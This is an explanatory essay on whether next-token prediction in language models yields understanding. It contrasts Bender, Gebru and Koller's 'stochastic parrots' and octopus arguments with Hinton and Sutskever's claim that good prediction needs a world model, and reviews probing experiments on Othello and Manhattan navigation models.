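# "Just predicting the next token": the stochastic parrots critics against Hinton and Sutskever

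## Next-token prediction and what the two sides disagree about

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers first train them on a single task, predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Researchers agree on how this training works, but since 2020 they have argued about what a model can learn from it. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors hold that it learns the forms of language without their meaning. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever hold that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced the text.

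### How developers train a model

Training starts with cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "kettle" may be one token, while a rarer word may be split into three or four. The model's input and output both consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more.

Take a text that begins "The kettle is on the". The network processes those tokens and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, say 1/2 to "stove", 1/4 to "counter" and the rest to everything else. The text already contains the true continuation, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

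loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | text so far)

If the next token is "stove", the loss is 1 bit, because the model gave that token a probability of 1/2. If it is "counter", which had a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. The loss is about 10 bits for a token given a probability of one in a thousand, and zero for a token given a probability of 1. A network that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 15.6 bits every time, which is roughly where an untrained network starts.

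Over a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, developers try to lower the average:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to N

Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a token with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/4 has a total loss of 3 bits, the same as a two-token sequence with probability 1/8. Lowering the loss on single tokens is therefore the same as raising the probability the model gives to whole texts.

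Next the training program adjusts the weights, the network's billions of internal numbers. It calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Doing this after each example would make the weights fluctuate (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*), so developers average the errors over a batch of examples and adjust the weights using that average. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

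Minimizing this loss pushes a model towards the true spread of continuations, rather than towards picking only the most likely word. Suppose that sentences like the one about the kettle continue with "stove" half the time, and with "counter" and "fire" a quarter of the time each. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits. A model that gives "stove" a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.8 bits. The 1.5 bits that remain for the first model come from uncertainty in the texts themselves, and no model that sees only those five words can remove them.

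Older language models, called n-gram models, also predicted the next word, but they used a table of counts of short word sequences. The Stanford lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* explain that both kinds of model assign probabilities and generate text by sampling possible next words. When a sequence never occurred in its data, an n-gram model has to fall back on counts for shorter sequences, whereas a neural network computes the probabilities from its weights. The loss measures how good the network's predictions are but doesn't determine how it computes them, and much of the later argument is about what that computation involves.

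### How a model writes

To produce text, a program runs the model on the text so far, draws one token from the resulting probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Developers can have the model always choose the most likely token, or they can have it sample from the probabilities. If it samples, they can also set a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the probabilities first. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6; at higher temperatures, rare words turn up more often. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see, and asks evaluators to report their prompts and settings. That is sound advice for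 this dispute, because both camps have often cited screenshots, and a single silly or brilliant answer is only one sample.

Writing one token at a time also doesn't show whether a system plans ahead. Any process that produces text, including a person typing, has some probability of producing each next word given the words before it, and those probabilities together describe its output completely. A system could write this way whether it looks no further than the next word or has the end of the sentence ready before it starts.

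### What comes after pretraining

A base model continues text. Give it a question and it may carry on with four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Turning it into an assistant takes post-training, a further round of training that Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe in stages. (Hendrik Kempt works in applied ethics, Alon Lavie in language technology.)

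Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on problems with worked solutions written by people. This is still imitation of existing text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank solutions that the model has generated, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their rankings, and the training program changes the language model's weights to raise the scores the reward model gives it. For mathematics and code, developers can use a more direct method, in which a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code works and the result serves as the reward.

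In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer and learns from an external grade, instead of learning to predict the next token of a text somebody has already written. Post-training, as Lin stresses, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it does more than add manners to a pure text predictor.

The most consequential result so far is the "reasoning model", which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Kempt and Lavie count OpenAI's o1 as the first. Each token such a model generates becomes part of its next input, so it can try one approach, correct it and continue from there. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the standard type of network in language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems with such steps than without them. They conclude that the parrot comparison suited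 earlier models but should now be dropped, though they still deny that reasoning models understand in the demanding philosophical sense. Their case rests on what the systems can do and how they use their own output, so a critic who thinks no performance, however good, amounts to understanding could accept nearly all of it.

Lin notes that pretraining also increasingly includes data other than text, and many current assistants have learned from images. Products then give the model tools. In one of Lin's examples, GeneGPT, researchers connected a code-writing language model to online genetics databases. The model still worked by next-token prediction, but with access to the databases, GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

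"Trained only to predict text" describes only the first stage of training, which complicates both sides' arguments. An argument about what a system can learn from text alone does not automatically apply to one that has also been trained on images, human ratings and checked answers. But a reasoning model's success on a hard problem is poor evidence for the power of prediction, because the success may come from reinforcement learning. A base model trained only on text would be the cleanest test, but hardly anyone outside research uses one.

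### What the word "just" runs together

"It is just predicting the next token" can be an answer to any of these questions:

- What task did the developers train the system on?
- What computation does the trained network carry out when it produces a token?
- Does the system mean or understand anything?

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, someone might say that a chatbot learned chess by predicting the next move in written records and that its network keeps track of where every piece stands, but that it means nothing by "checkmate".

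Everyone agrees that a base model's task is to predict the next token. How the network does this is an empirical question that can't be answered from the loss formula. It might rely on a huge stock of surface patterns, or it might build a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the text describes, and use that to produce its output. Researchers can investigate this by reading and altering the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. Lin objects that the slogan treats a correct description of the training as a complete account of the system.

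Whether the system means or understands anything depends partly on what those words require. Lin credits current models with "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not with the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Bender would not accept this use of the word. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) repeat the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has begged the question. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone can be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Bender and Inie add that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

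Lin and Bender could agree on everything a chatbot did and still disagree about whether it understood, because the two camps define understanding differently. Experiments on a model's activations can give people reason to change their beliefs about what it computes, but deciding whether that computation amounts to understanding also requires a definition.

### The dispute from 2020 to 2026

The argument in its present form dates from 2020, when Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Bender later said they wrote it in reaction to widespread claims that language models "understand" language. Its best-known passage is a thought experiment about an octopus that learns from text messages alone. In her 2023 profile of Bender for *New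 York Magazine*, Elizabeth Weil called the work "the octopus paper".

A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021. The fourth name on the paper, "Shmargaret Shmitchell", stands for the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom Bender (2022) lists among her collaborators in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The paper was already famous by the time of the conference. Gebru had left Google in a conflict over it, and the press coverage that Bender collects on her page *Stochastic Parrots* starts in December 2020. Most of the paper concerns the environmental cost of large models, the biases in their training data and the harm that synthetic text can do. The point about meaning is only one part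 of the paper, but it is the part that became widely known through the phrase.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In interviews during 2023, Hinton and Sutskever brought their reply to the critics to a wide public, arguing that good prediction requires understanding. Sutskever was then chief scientist of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His work on neural networks earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

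In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added a new kind of evidence to the argument. They published experiments on what happens inside a model as it writes rhyming verse, including whether it selects a rhyme before it begins the line.

Bender has not changed her position. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) repeated that language models "are trained on the task of string prediction: their only input is form". The example on her slide was GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020. Her statement is exactly right for GPT-3, but for a 2026 assistant it leaves out the images and the post-training. Her list of press appearances, *Media*, includes a June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum* that revisits the parrots paper five years on. Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, was still explaining what language models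 "actually are" in November 2026, on a podcast episode that Duran (2026) introduced, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

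## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender's statement that a language model's "only input is form" goes back to the argument she and Koller made in 2020. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the same dispute kept coming back on Twitter until Koller suggested settling it with a peer-reviewed paper. Bender said the paper "did not put an end to it."

### From definitions to the conclusion

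Much of the argument lies in its definitions. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for anything observable about language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. People produce these forms for a purpose, such as getting someone to open a window or finding out when Malala Yousafzai was born. Bender and Koller call that purpose the communicative intent, and they define meaning as a relation between the two:

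M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) for which a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

An expression has a conventional meaning, the part that stays constant wherever people use it. Listeners usually work out that meaning first, then combine it with the situation and with guesses about the speaker to understand what the speaker intends. In one example, a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, and the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

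Communicative intents concern things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts or imaginary worlds. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contain expressions but no intents. They conclude that such data do not provide enough signal for a system to learn M, the relation between expressions and intents. They argue that it cannot learn conventional meanings either, because those also require a link to something outside the text, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true.

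A toy language shows why more text would not help. It has two words, one meaning "light" and the other "dark", which its speakers use equally often and in perfectly mirrored ways. If the two words swapped meanings, the texts would look the same, so a reader could not work out which word means "light" from any amount of text. Real languages are far less symmetrical, and much of the later criticism of the argument starts from that difference.

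Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart when a person in the room spoke to them but not when they heard recordings. These findings are reasonable evidence against the claim that children learn language just by listening, but weaker evidence about what a system could extract from trillions of tokens.

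### The octopus test

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at statistics and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

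At first this works. A and B mostly exchange small talk, which has a social purpose and only needs to be coherent, so O can produce new messages like those B used to send.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it could not pick out either from a set of objects. But B has often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it.

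Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say O would fail, because an answer has to fit real sticks and a real bear in a situation that A and B never discussed. A would notice the deception if she survived the attack.

The story combines the claim that training on form alone cannot, in principle, teach meaning with the prediction that a system trained this way would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". The philosopher John Searle accepted something like the first claim without the second. In his Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows rulebooks well enough to give perfect Chinese answers, but understands none of them. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect the answers to go wrong eventually.

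That prediction is hard to refute because it doesn't specify a test or a date by which the system must fail it. A failure doesn't prove the principle either, since systems can give bad answers for many other reasons.

### Java programs and photographs

Two further thought experiments do not require creativity under pressure. In one, developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets no compiler and no examples of what a program does when it runs. Then somebody asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so anyone can check the answer without arguing about hidden intent.

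In the other, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. At test time, it is given a photograph and asked how many dogs in it are jumping.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and designed them that way to make readers notice what is missing from the training data. The photograph test shows this better because nothing in its set-up links the word "dog" to any region of an image, whereas Java code, as critics soon pointed out, contains much information about what it does.

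### What GPT-2 did, and what later models do

Bender and Koller also gave the bear prompt to a real system, the 774-million-weight version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but not what the words mean.

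Bender and Koller's other prompt was "Three plus five equals". Four of GPT-2's five continuations gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth turned into a story without answering. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on string prediction.

This part of the argument failed almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a month before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their work. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried the same kinds of prompts on it. In July, Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, reported in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so it met Bender and Koller's definition of a pure language model.

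Models from 2025 and 2026 can do all of this. They give sensible advice about bears, solve problems in research mathematics, work out what short programs print and count dogs in photographs. They can also pass for people, which was O's task. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported that GPT-4 could already do this.

However, these successes are weaker evidence against the claim of principle than they seem. Current assistants have also learned from images paired with text, human ratings and automatically checked answers, and Bender and Koller never said that a system with such data could not learn meaning. GPT-3's sums are a fairer test, but arithmetic is unusually easy for a system that sees only text, because the correct answer to "three plus five" is itself a word and the web is full of correct sums. Getting them right shows that text can teach the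 structure of a subject, but not that a system could connect words to physical objects, for example by finding a coconut on a beach.

### What Bender and Koller concede

Their claim is narrower than its reputation, largely because they allow exceptions. If the training data include photographs, or signs of whether a conversation succeeded, a system could learn meaning to the extent that those data reflect communicative intent. A sufficiently sophisticated network might also learn some aspects of meaning from labelled data such as a reading-comprehension dataset, which specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning.

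Bender and Koller also allow an exception to the Java test. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a function should return for a given input. They agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They count that as partial grounding, their term for a connection to something outside the text.

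Bender and Koller's most damaging concession concerns translation. In 2018, researchers built systems that translated between two languages after training on separate texts in each, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They say it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

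That reply preserves the principle but weakens the prediction. If accurate translation does not require understanding meaning, it is unclear why giving advice on catapults should require it. Bender and Koller answer that people keep having new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that has learned general rules does not need to memorize every case. People who have learned to add, for example, can add numbers they have never seen before.

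The critics also deny that a network's internal representations count as meaning. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) comes close to testing the critics' definition of understanding directly. In its examples, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final message is the same in both cases, and only the words before it reveal which the sender wants. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a model's activations, on a token inside that final message. They use 60 objects and eight phrasings of each intent, and test the probe on phrasings it has not seen.

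The paper's full title says that models "represent communicative intent more reliably than they act on it". This looks a lot like getting from the expression, e, to the intent, i. Bender and Koller could answer that the sender's wish was already in the earlier text, and that the researchers supplied the labels connecting the activations to a wish. This answer fits their definition, but it leaves unclear what any experiment on a model's activations could show them.

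### Two replies

In the *Quanta* interviews Michael called his essay a "takedown", though he had asked Bender to read a draft and corrected some misunderstandings. He begins by defending the octopus thought experiment against people who thought GPT-3 had refuted it. He says the story illustrates what the octopus lacks, and that recalling something like official advice on bears would not supply it.

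He criticizes the GPT-2 experiments just as strongly. O had to produce B's replies after practising predicting them, but GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, which are full of jokes, fiction and mistakes. People probably write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", because the fact that pigs walk is too obvious to report. A model that continues a sentence with a falsehood may be predicting correctly, so its wrong answers are poor evidence of what it has failed to learn.

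His main objection is that learning systems often recover things they never observe. Suppose O has worked out from the messages how every color word ranks from light to dark, warm to cool, and washed-out to vivid, but has no idea what "light" or "warm" refers to. O then swims to the surface, and A demonstrates those few words. O can now use "lavender" correctly without having seen anyone point at something lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly from the messages underwater and partly from the demonstration on land.

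Matching ten words one-to-one with ten colors allows 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings, so picking the right one takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits. If patterns in the text rule out all but two pairings, one being the other with light and dark reversed, only one bit is missing, and a single demonstration supplies it. Strictly speaking, O did not know the meaning relation before the demonstration, but nearly all the information needed to establish it came from form. Bender accepted part of this in an online discussion of the paper, saying that with a "toe hold" somewhere, a learner could in principle use the structure of language "to get a long ways". Nobody knows how small a toehold would be enough for a whole language.

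Michael thinks that ordinary text may already contain some of it. When a Java file reads `assertEquals(f(x),` the next token is usually part of the value that f returns for x, so predicting it well amounts to running the function, even if no developer points out the unit test. But he thinks a system that only observes may confuse programmers' habits in choosing test cases with the rules of Java.

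Michael rejects the claim that form alone cannot teach meaning, at least in its sweeping version. He doesn't dispute the definition, and even agrees that if understanding is the relation between language and communicative intent, language models don't have it. He considers the octopus thought experiment a poor test but a useful warning against using the word "understanding" loosely.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, criticizes the same step on different grounds. Guerzhoy, who teaches the debate to undergraduates in Toronto, compares O to early astronomers. They too watched patterns they could not explain, and went through several wrong theories before finding better ones. Guerzhoy notes that O, unlike the astronomers, has no influence over what he observes, at least until he joins the conversation, and that this may affect how fast he learns. O could choose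 between theories using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. He could consider every theory of life above the water and settle on the simplest one that accounts for the messages. Guerzhoy argues that the failed arithmetic prediction came from overlooking this kind of built-in preference, which researchers call an inductive bias.

The comparison works for structure but not for reference. Astronomers could see Mars, while O has only messages about things nobody has shown him. In the two-word language, the theory that swaps "light" and "dark" is as simple as the correct one, so Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer either. One of Guerzhoy's questions for students suggests a better way for O to learn what words refer to. An octopus feels the tides, so if some words appear in the messages whenever the tide comes in, he can start matching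 words to the world. Guerzhoy jokingly calls this "cheating", and by Bender and Koller's standards it is, because O then has more than form.

### The stochastic parrot

The 2021 parrots paper reused this argument. The paper focuses on scale because it began when Gebru, then at Google, asked Bender whether she knew of any papers on the downsides of ever bigger language models. Bender and colleagues trace the growth from BERT in 2019, with 340 million weights, to Google's Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion. They also cite an estimate that developing one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

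The parrot passage explains one danger, that readers will mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the parrot need not repeat its training data word for word. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used a similar phrase, "randomized parrots".

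*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) includes an October 2024 interview in which Bender says that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which surely has an inner life. She also recalls that she and her co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper felt they were on "thin ice". In late 2020 people mostly used language models as components, for example to help a transcription program choose between similar-sounding words, and seldom to write text, a use the stochastic parrots paper addressed well before it became common.

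In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) describes the phrase as part of "an increasingly contested analogy". Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, published an update in 2026 headed "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". Bender published her own, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, that May. In it she writes that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and grants that models trained on images together with text have a very thin kind of understanding. This fits the 2020 definition, since pictures are outside language, but it means that the claim that text alone cannot in principle teach meaning no longer fully covers most current assistants. Their understanding becomes a question of degree, and the definition provides no way to measure it.

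Even if the phrase is a description, it can still be tested and found wrong. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, because chance cannot explain why GPT-2 failed at three plus five while its successors get such sums right. A more charitable reading is that pretraining rewards likely text, and so favors true statements only where they are likely. That is correct for pretraining, but not for later training in which a program rewards correct answers.

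The 2021 paper makes a stronger claim than the 2026 post suggests. Next to the passage on parrots, Bender and colleagues write that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world". The first denial may follow from how they define meaning, but the second is hard to read as anything but a claim about what happens inside the network. Researchers can look for such a model in a network's activations. If they find one that the network uses to write its text, the 2021 claim is wrong, even if Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is right.

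## The argument that accurate prediction requires understanding the world

Sutskever thinks that prediction produces the kind of world model that the parrots paper rules out. In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a network trained to predict text seems to learn only statistical correlations. But to compress them really well, he said, it has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He called text "a projection of the world", including people's hopes, motives and dealings with one another. The same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

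Sutskever meant "compress" literally. A program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the model's total loss on that text. Lowering the loss therefore shrinks the file, and he argues that the best way to shrink it is to find the hidden causes of what people write. His early evidence came from a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Sentiment is fairly easy to discover this way because it affects word choice throughout a review.

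Bender and Koller had also described language as a projection, in their case of a speaker's intents into forms. Both sides therefore agree that text reflects something beyond itself, but they disagree about how much of it a learner can recover. The argument for recovering more is that many varied texts together rule out most of the explanations that would fit any one of them, just as shadows cast from different angles narrow down the shape of an object.

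Sutskever points out that text-only networks can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, even though they have never seen anything. He says visual information leaks into text slowly, which matters less to a network that reads trillions of words than to a person who hears one or two billion in a lifetime. He compares text and vision to currencies with an exchange rate, and doubts that anything is strictly impossible to learn from text. But his example concerns how colors relate to each other, while Bender and Koller's argument is strongest on what color words refer to.

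### Hinton's version

Hinton made a similar argument on *60 Minutes* in October 2023 (CBS News, *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton*). He agreed that chatbots are just trying to predict the next word, but called it "crazy" to conclude that they aren't intelligent, because he thinks predicting the next word very accurately takes real intelligence.

Hinton then gave GPT-4 a puzzle he had devised. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. If he wants every room to be white in two years, what should he do? GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. It added that if he painted the yellow rooms white anyway, the color might end up slightly off, a problem Hinton had not thought of.

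That is a good answer, and GPT-4 probably could not have copied it from a page about the same puzzle. But it is only one example, and GPT-4 had also learned from images and human ratings.

Hinton also thinks people work in much the same way. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he tells Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* that choosing the next word of a half-finished sentence involves "more or less everything you ever learned". He says that doing autocomplete properly requires understanding how the world works, and he cheerfully calls Rothman "just an auto-complete device".

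Hinton's confidence predates ChatGPT. In a 2018 lecture, quoted in a book excerpt by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026), he said that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". Wright points out that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, yet it develops its own way of representing what words mean during training.

### The premises

Put together, the two men's argument runs roughly as follows:

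1. What people write depends on facts about the world and about themselves, many of which the text never states.
2. No system can predict certain tokens well unless its predictions take those facts into account.
3. Training keeps lowering the loss, so a large enough network with enough text will come to represent those facts and use them.
4. Representing the facts behind a text, and using them to predict it, amounts to understanding it.

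Bender could accept that writing depends on unstated facts and still deny that representing them is understanding, since her definition requires a link to communicative intent. That disagreement is about what "understanding" means. The claim that training will lead a network to represent the facts is empirical, and it's less secure than it sounds, because training rewards better predictions however the network arrives at them.

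### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever's own example shows that accurate prediction may or may not require understanding. In a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues, the detective gathers everyone on the last page and says that the name of the culprit is... Sutskever asks what it would take to predict the next word.

Suppose there are four suspects. A model that does not use the clues gives each a probability of 1/4, so its loss on the culprit's name is 2 bits. A model that uses the clues to identify the culprit gives that name a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, so its loss is −log₂ 0.97, or about 0.04 bits, which is about 1.96 bits lower.

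A model can't lower its loss by guessing confidently. If it assigns a probability of 0.97 to the wrong person, its loss is about 6.6 bits. A model that always put 0.97 on its favorite suspect would have to be right in just over 70% of novels to have a lower average loss than one that gave every suspect equal probability. Training therefore rewards solving the case each time such a page comes up.

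But the novel is 100,000 tokens long, so 1.96 bits comes to about 0.00002 bits per token. If the model became slightly better at predicting commas, and its loss fell by a hundredth of a bit on every tenth token, its total loss over the book would fall by 100 bits, about fifty times as much as from identifying the murderer. Two models could therefore have almost the same average loss even if only one of them can identify the murderer.

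The sum understates the value of following the plot, since a reader who suspects the doctor also predicts the doctor's lies and nervous pauses better. But a model can also save bits without following the plot. Crime writers seldom make the most obvious suspect guilty. If that habit alone let a model give the culprit a probability of 1/2, the model would get about half of the saving without connecting any clues. For a famous novel, it might have memorized a plot summary. To distinguish these shortcuts from following the plot, a researcher would have to write new mysteries in which the clues implicate one character and the conventions of the genre suggest another.

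### Objections from Gelman and Marcus

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, bases his objection on his own experience at work. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), he describes research meetings in which someone's problem reminds him of a related one and he responds with a story or a suggestion. This is often useful and takes little thought. At some point he has to stop and reason carefully, and the change feels to him like going from jogging to running. He suspects that Hinton concentrates so consistently that he doesn't notice the shallower kind of thinking, and so credits chatbots with something they aren't doing.

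Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter replied in the comments that even an ordinary conversation requires keeping track of who did what to whom, and that people tend to call whatever does this a model of the world. He also cited Herbert Simon's theory that practice turns experts' slow chains of reasoning into quick associations. If that is right, Gelman's effortless remarks draw on years of effort. But Gelman is right that plenty of good prose takes little thought to continue, which fits the arithmetic of the novel. Hinton's claim, though, is about being "really good" at prediction, which depends on a small share of difficult tokens.

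Another commenter asked how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to predict well. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT does not understand could conclude from its success that there must be another way.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a way to predict text without understanding it. He does so in replies he wrote into the *60 Minutes* transcript, which Stephen Downes answers in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* Marcus says that a system with a large enough database could do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and repeating what came next. He could do this himself in Ancient Greek, he says, without understanding the language, if he had enough text on file. He admits that language models don't just look things up, but denies that good prediction necessarily implies understanding.

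Downes answers that a transformer finds connections between words instead of retrieving sentences. Marcus also lists mistakes. One chatbot had learned that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son but could not infer that she is his mother, and another got the weights of feathers and bricks wrong. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Marcus quotes Hinton's response that people make things up all the time too. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single mistake disproves understanding, but it gives no reason to think that chatbots understand. Particular mistakes also go out of date quickly. Whether a network can predict well by relying on shortcuts matters more, and researchers can test that in worlds small enough to know completely.

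### A board inside a network

The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change color. Whether a move is legal depends on the colors of discs all over the board, which a list of moves doesn't state directly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named one of 60 squares, and the network received no rules and no picture of the board. Its top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. The researchers also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This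 network's error rate was still only 0.02%, so recalling games from training cannot explain its success.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes had error rates above 20% until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white.

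A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations during a run until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then checked the network's predicted moves against the rules for the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06.

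Training on prediction alone can therefore give a network a world model that it uses, and this is the strongest experimental support for Sutskever's claim. The result is not limited to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules, and random games contain no habits of play that a network could learn instead of tracking the board.

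### Good directions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves something close to Sutskever's claim for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. A model that identifies exactly which tokens can come next after every possible sequence has recovered the rules of that world.

They also show that almost perfect predictions are not enough to establish that a model understands the world. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. If the players choose columns at random, its loss is also as low as possible for most of the game.

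Their main experiment represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between pairs of points, wrote them as turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The transformer trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures. Its next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, a probe could read its current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

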